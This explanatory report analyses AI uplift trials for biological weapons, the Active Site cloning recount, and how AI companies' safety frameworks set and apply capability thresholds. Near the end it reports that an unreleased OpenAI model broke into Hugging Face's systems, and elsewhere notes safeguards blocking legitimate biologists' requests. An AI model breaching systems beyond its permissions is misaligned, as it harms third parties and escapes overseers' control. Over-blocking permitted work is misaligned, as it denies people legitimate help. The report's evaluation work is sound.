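A longer trial would more clearly improve statistical power. If the internet group's success rate on the core sequence rose to 20%, about 60 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Whether or not the extra time favoured AI, a trial with the same number of participants could then answer the original question.

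### The recount of the cloning task

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a new analysis of the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the trial's cloning task. Before the hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable way to join them. Both choices can be made at a computer, so AI should have been especially useful for them.

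The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people with AI as having requested the correct materials. But many had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues instead looked at what each person used in their last attempt. Only 29 had an approach that could have worked. Another 27 had used the wrong pieces, and four had used the right pieces with the wrong method.

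| Outcome for the 77 people with AI | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 | 17 |
| Wrong materials or method | 4 | 31 |
| Workable approach, but failed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

The overall success rate is 12 out of 77 in both columns, but the explanation for the failures changes. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 44 had a correct starting point by the original count, which suggests they lacked hands-on skill. By the recount, only 17 did, and the other 31 were following a plan that could not succeed. The success rate among people with a workable approach rises from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29).

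Rodriguez and colleagues describe the 41% as an upper estimate, because people with a wrong plan might also have failed at the hands-on work. The 29 people who chose correctly may have been more careful or skilled than the rest. If the other 31 had received a correct plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12, raising the cloning success rate from 16% to 32%.

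The effect on the core sequence would have been smaller. Only 14 people in the AI group produced the virus, so perfect advice on cloning alone could not have raised the group's success rate on the whole sequence above 18%.

The conversations are evidence that the models caused at least part of the problem. Hong and colleagues had already found that the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made. The newer models also respond much better to poorly written questions, which matters for novices who don't know what information to provide.

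Better advice makes a larger uplift plausible in a new trial, but testing the advice alone cannot show how large it would be, because people would still have to ask for help, follow it correctly and do the work by hand. In the 2025 trial, the internet group requested correct materials at a similar rate to the AI group and completed the cloning slightly more often, so AI seems to have added little on this task. The recount of the AI group does not show that AI's advice was worse than what people could find online.

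### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Some people took the trial as evidence that a lack of tacit knowledge stops novices, while others thought the 2025 models were too weak.

Some of what the participants reported fits the first explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to describe. Between weeks 2 and 8, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it came to think it would have helped them more.

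The results by task fit the tacit-knowledge explanation less well. Cell culture depends heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded at it, and AI appeared to help. AI did not help with the cloning task, even though the crucial choice could be made on a computer. If tacit knowledge were the only obstacle, AI would have helped more with cloning than with cell culture.

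Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing unfamiliar failures takes years of experience. They add, in a passage Turner (2026) quotes in *October 2026 links*, that people can become competent at techniques such as cell culture within a few weeks.

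The trial roughly supports that estimate. Half of the internet group had succeeded at cell culture by day 45, after about 130 hours of sessions, or just over three full working weeks, but 45% had still not succeeded by the end. The trial also provides little evidence about the harder kinds of tacit knowledge, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the cloning and let people do the tasks separately. Jia and colleagues argue only that laboratory inexperience should not count as a reliable barrier, not that basic skills are enough to develop a weapon.

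Poor use of AI could also explain the weak results. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify a problem. But participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and neither were those who uploaded more images. These comparisons do not show that AI was useless, because struggling participants may have asked it for more help. A trial could test whether skill at using AI matters by giving much more training to a randomly chosen group of participants.

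### Whether novices are the right people to test

In a post for METR, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, considers the result good evidence that mid-2025 AI posed less danger than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, but warns that such trials may underestimate what AI can do in the real world. The trials measure the model's ability together with the participants' skill at using it, and people can take months to learn to use a model well or build better tools around it. On the other hand, a real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, which the trial provided.

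Critics of the design argue that novices are the wrong group to study. People with some training know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model first. By the time a trial finds a large uplift for novices, AI may have been helping more capable people for a long time. Past attackers also often had training. Members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had degrees in chemistry and biology, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

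The argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a mass attack. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but an average of only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology PhDs. To add as much risk through experts as through novices, AI would have to raise each expert's chance of success by 1,500 times as many percentage points. This calculation assumes that dangerous intentions are equally common in both groups, and it leaves out people between the two extremes, such as science graduates who lack one or two specific skills.

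Trials of experts would be harder to run because two experts may differ by decades of experience, while novices all start from a similar level. A crossover trial can address this by having each person work both with AI and without it, as ten of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study did. Such a trial needs fewer people, but the researchers have to find tasks of equal difficulty and prevent people from applying what they learned in the first task to the second. Righetti adds that experts are harder to recruit, and that success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure.

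These trials are slow whichever group researchers choose. Setting up the Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Righetti puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, two of the biology question sets that Zhang and colleagues used. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from product releases, and using the results to check the faster tests that companies run on each new model. This would work only if a company could still strengthen a model's safeguards after release, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the model.

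## How safety frameworks define a dangerous gain

Trials such as Active Site's measure how much AI helps people, but they don't determine how much help is too much. AI companies set that limit in safety frameworks, which are published policies that require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. To compare a trial's result with a threshold, a reader needs to know whose success counts, at which task, compared with what, and by how much it must rise. Few thresholds quantify the rise.

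### The wording of the thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

| OpenAI threshold | Who gains | Compared with | Task | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited use of tools available in 2021 | Creating known threats | None |
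| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Experts, or the model working alone | Not stated | Developing a dangerous new threat, or producing one without human help | None |
| AI self-improvement, High | Every OpenAI researcher | Their 2024 baseline | Research, with help equal to a mid-career engineer's | None |
| AI self-improvement, Critical (one of two criteria) | OpenAI's research as a whole | Progress in 2024 | Producing a new generation of models | One-fifth of the time, for several months |

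OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on the company's legal duties, keeps the 2021 baseline, which predates ChatGPT. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the baseline may change.

The missing number matters most for novices. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High threshold for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. If 100,000 novices tried, 10 would succeed at the lower figure and all 100,000 at the higher one.

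Other companies' thresholds differ in whom the AI helps and what its help is compared with. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) examines the wording of five companies' frameworks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's threshold is met if the AI significantly helps people with an undergraduate-level background to obtain and deploy a weapon. Google DeepMind's concerns actors with no more than medium resources and covers the development, preparation and execution of an attack. Meta compares the uplift with what textbooks, the internet and existing AI provide. Amazon's is the only one of the five that requires the model to let non-experts produce and deploy a weapon "reliably". None of the phrases quoted in the paper gives a number for the gain.

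The same trial could therefore count under one framework but not another. For example, a control group that used existing AI would fit Meta's wording but not OpenAI's. Anthropic has used numerical thresholds in its own trials, but one was a ratio its trial could not have reached.

Legal definitions quantify the harm instead. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The risks the framework covers include a model "materially" contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It describes the CBRN risk as significantly lowering the barriers for "malicious actors", or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve, at any stage from design to use. That description specifies no skill level or baseline, although the framework's more detailed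 biology threshold specifies both.

Suppose AI doubled the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people, from 0.1% to 0.2%. The attack would kill far more than 50 people, but the definition doesn't specify whether that increase in risk counts as a material contribution.

Vague wording also makes the frameworks hard to enforce. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

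They also accept that some discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain. They score written commitments, and a company with a vague framework may still make careful decisions.

### A baseline that moves with each release

Suppose 5% of novices succeed at a dangerous task without AI, and each of three successive models raises the success rate by half.

| Tools available | Success rate | Ratio to previous row | Ratio to no AI |
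|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | – | 1 |
| Model 1 | 7.5% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Model 2 | 11.3% | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Model 3 | 16.9% | 1.5 | 3.4 |

If the company acts only when a model doubles its predecessor's success rate, it never acts, even though the success rate more than triples overall. If it instead compares each model with a fixed baseline of no AI, it acts at Model 2.

A rule that compares each model with the previous one also depends on how often the company releases models. If it released twice as many over the same period, each would raise success by only about 22% and stay further below the limit, even though the total gain would be the same.

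A fixed baseline suits decisions about how strong safeguards should be. If Model 3's safeguards fail, an attacker gains everything the model can provide, including the abilities it shares with earlier models. A fixed baseline also suits governments deciding how much to spend on defences, because they have to prepare for the total risk.

A current baseline suits decisions about whether to release a particular model. If anyone can already download a model as helpful as Model 2, withholding Model 3 would prevent at most a 5.6-percentage-point rise in novices' success rate, from 11.3% to 16.9%. Comparing Model 3 with no AI gives a rise of 11.9 points, but more than half of that would occur even if the company withheld the model.

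This argument works only if attackers can use the older model without safeguards. Suppose instead that Model 2 is available only with safeguards, and that novices who use it succeed 6% of the time. If Model 3's safeguards were useless, its release would raise their success rate from 6% to 16.9%, a ratio of 2.8. Testing both models without safeguards would give a ratio of only 1.5 and understate the danger.

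Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, a baseline that could let standards weaken across the industry. If each company accepts slightly more risk than its rivals' latest model poses, the total risk can grow without limit. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar protections.

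A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness, because once one model has passed the threshold, almost every later one will pass it too. The threshold then can't distinguish a small improvement from a large one. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step change in biological ability, but OpenAI still rated the model High for biology and chemistry. The two assessments are consistent because SecureBio compared the model with its predecessors, while OpenAI's threshold compares it with the tools of 2021.

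A trial could answer both questions by having three groups: one without AI, one with the AI already available, and one with the new model. The extra group would make the trial more expensive, and recruiting a group that really works without AI is becoming difficult.

### Keeping AI out of the control group

Search engines now often answer questions with AI-written summaries, so a person who has only the internet may still be using AI. Zhang and colleagues turned off Google's summaries for their control group, and Gupta and colleagues gave theirs a traditional search engine. Participants in both groups could still use what they had learned from chatbots before the trial, and could still find AI-written text on web pages.

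When some of the control group benefit from AI, the measured uplift shrinks. Suppose the true success rates are 5% without AI and 16.9% with it, but 30% of the control group get AI's full benefit. The control group's rate then rises to 8.6%, and the risk ratio falls from 3.4 to 2.0. The trial would need more than twice as many participants to have the same chance of detecting the effect. If half of the control group benefit, the ratio falls to 1.5.

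Excluding control participants who used AI could bias the comparison in the same way as uneven dropout, because those who struggled most may be the ones who turned to AI. Researchers can instead record who used AI and adjust the result. In the example, the measured difference is 8.3 points and 70% of the control group worked without AI, so the estimated effect is 8.3/0.7, or 11.9 points. This estimate is correct only if AI helped the control participants who used it as much as it helped the AI group.

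Whether AI summaries contaminate a control group depends on the question. They belong in the comparison if a company wants to know what its new model adds to existing tools, but they are a problem if it wants to measure the total effect of AI. A comparison with 2021 is even harder, because researchers would need search results from that year and participants who had not been influenced by years of AI use.

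They could reuse the results of internet-only groups from older trials, such as Active Site's, where 6.6% of that group completed the core tasks. Comparing the new trial with those results would be fair only if it used the same tasks, scoring and time limits, and had similar participants.

### What the STREAM standard asks companies to disclose

Readers can judge such comparisons only if the company describes them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts. The standard's first version covers benchmarks, and the paper adds preliminary guidance on human uplift trials.

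Under the standard, a company should explain which threat a test is relevant to and which results would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. It should also report the number of questions, how it scored them, how much human graders agreed, the exact model version, which safeguards were active, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the results.

If the company compares the model with people, it should describe who they were, how it recruited them, how it got them to perform at their best, and how their test differed from the model's. If it has no human comparison, it should explain why and provide a different comparison. A useful description of an uplift trial's control group would also list the AI tools its members could use and the date of the trial.

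STREAM also covers the decision that follows a test. A company should state what evidence would disprove its conclusion and whether it registered those criteria in advance. It should also disclose any notable disagreements about the results and how much time its staff had to interpret them before release. If publishing some details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving those details to an independent body, which can then vouch for the test in the company's report.

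The standard concerns only the quality of reporting. A company could disclose everything on the list and still have chosen a poor comparison or an arbitrary threshold.

### Amazon's rule for a material gain

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Amazon, tried to turn the frameworks' wording into a rule that a trial can apply. They had 527 non-experts plan hypothetical attacks, each in one of the four CBRN areas. For every area except nuclear, participants needed at least one relevant university-level course but could not have finished a relevant degree. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

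The researchers defined two estimands, the exact quantities a study is designed to estimate. Generative uplift is the difference between plans people wrote with the model from the start and plans others wrote with only the internet. Revisionist uplift is the improvement when people write a plan without the model and then revise it with the model.

| Group | Day 1 (six hours) | Day 2 (four hours) |
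|---|---|---|
| A | Plans without the model | Revises the plan with the model |
| B | Plans without the model | Absent |
| C | Plans with the model | Absent |

Generative uplift compares group C with the first-day plans of groups A and B. Revisionist uplift compares group A's second day with its first.

The distinction is useful because attackers may already have a plan when they start using a model. In at least one area, the two kinds of uplift were statistically significant in opposite directions, so a study of only one kind could have been misleading. But the revisionist estimate has no control group. Group A had four more hours and a second look at its work, which might have improved the plans even without AI. Asking half of group B to return and revise without the model would have separated the model's effect from the effect of the extra time and second look.

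Experts scored each stage of a plan for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and chance of success. The researchers call a gain material if, on at least one measure, both kinds of uplift are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests and each is at least 10% of the measure's range.

Requiring both gains to reach 10% of the range makes false alarms rarer but real gains easier to miss. If both true gains were exactly 10%, each estimate would fall short about half the time. If the errors were independent, both estimates would reach 10% in only about a quarter of studies.

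The 10% rule also misses gains when success stays rare even with the model, because it requires a rise of 10 percentage points on a scale from 0% to 100%. Technical experts gave the biological plans written or revised with the model an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Even if the plans without the model had scored zero, the gain would have been far too small to count. A risk ratio, by contrast, can miss gains when the control score is high, because that limits how large the ratio can be.

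Gupta and colleagues therefore add further criteria. One is whether experts rate the model's instruction as expert-level in at least 10% of cases. Another is how the plans' estimated chance of success compares with the success rate of past plots.

| Area | Material gain? | Rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery | Limit, from past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
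| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

The model gave expert-level instruction in all four areas, but it produced a material gain only in the radiological area. A model can therefore give good explanations without making people's plans much better than they would be with the internet. The researchers report that they added safeguards for the radiological area and that the model no longer exceeded the limits in a second test.

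The last column makes it difficult to compare areas. The radiological limit is low because only 3 of 42 known plots led to the use of a weapon, and with so few cases the underlying rate could be from about 1.5% to 19.5%. If the radiological limit of 7% had applied to every area, the chemical and nuclear plans would have exceeded it and the biological plans would have been at the limit. If the chemical limit of 55% had applied, no area would have exceeded it. This criterion also ignores the control group, so it measures how good the plans were, not how much the model improved them.

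No one carried out the plans, so the chances of success are experts' guesses. The study's main contribution is a rule specific enough for other researchers to apply and criticise, unlike a phrase such as "significant help".

### Decisions when the evidence is unclear

Companies often have to decide before a trial can give a clear answer. OpenAI's governance framework states that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had reached it. For example, *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for an agent OpenAI launched in 2025, states that the company activated its High safeguards despite having no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic reasoned similarly when its trial of Claude Opus 4 gave a ratio just below its limit.

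The case for precaution is that missing a real danger would be worse than adding unnecessary safeguards. If it would be 20 times as bad, a company should add safeguards whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. "Cannot rule out" is a vaguer standard because it doesn't specify how small the chance must be before the company may ignore it.

Unnecessary safeguards also do harm, for example by blocking legitimate requests from biologists. OpenAI explains that some of its tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, but that a high score does not prove the model has reached it. As models improve and every new one scores highly on the easier tests, those tests can no longer rule out that a model has reached the threshold, and the company has to rely on expert judgment or slower trials.

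By 2026, the High rating for biology had become routine at OpenAI. The company gave it to all three models in the GPT-5.6 family, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, and to both GPT-6.2 models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Newer tests often have no threshold yet. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of one such test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran several weeks of simulated laboratory work without help. OpenAI had not decided what result would indicate "concerning uplift".

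On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced as a precaution that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in its unreleased model Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The Critical threshold concerns what a model can do by itself, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, so OpenAI did not need a human control group. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold (*Path to Astra*).

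The Preparedness Framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. During those 25 days, on 7 August, OpenAI tightened its security and paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, rather than treating the model as Critical and halting all development.

OpenAI later announced a broader slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI cited both the early evidence about Astra and an incident in which another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The slowdown therefore doesn't show how much OpenAI would have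 slowed development because of an uncertain test result alone.
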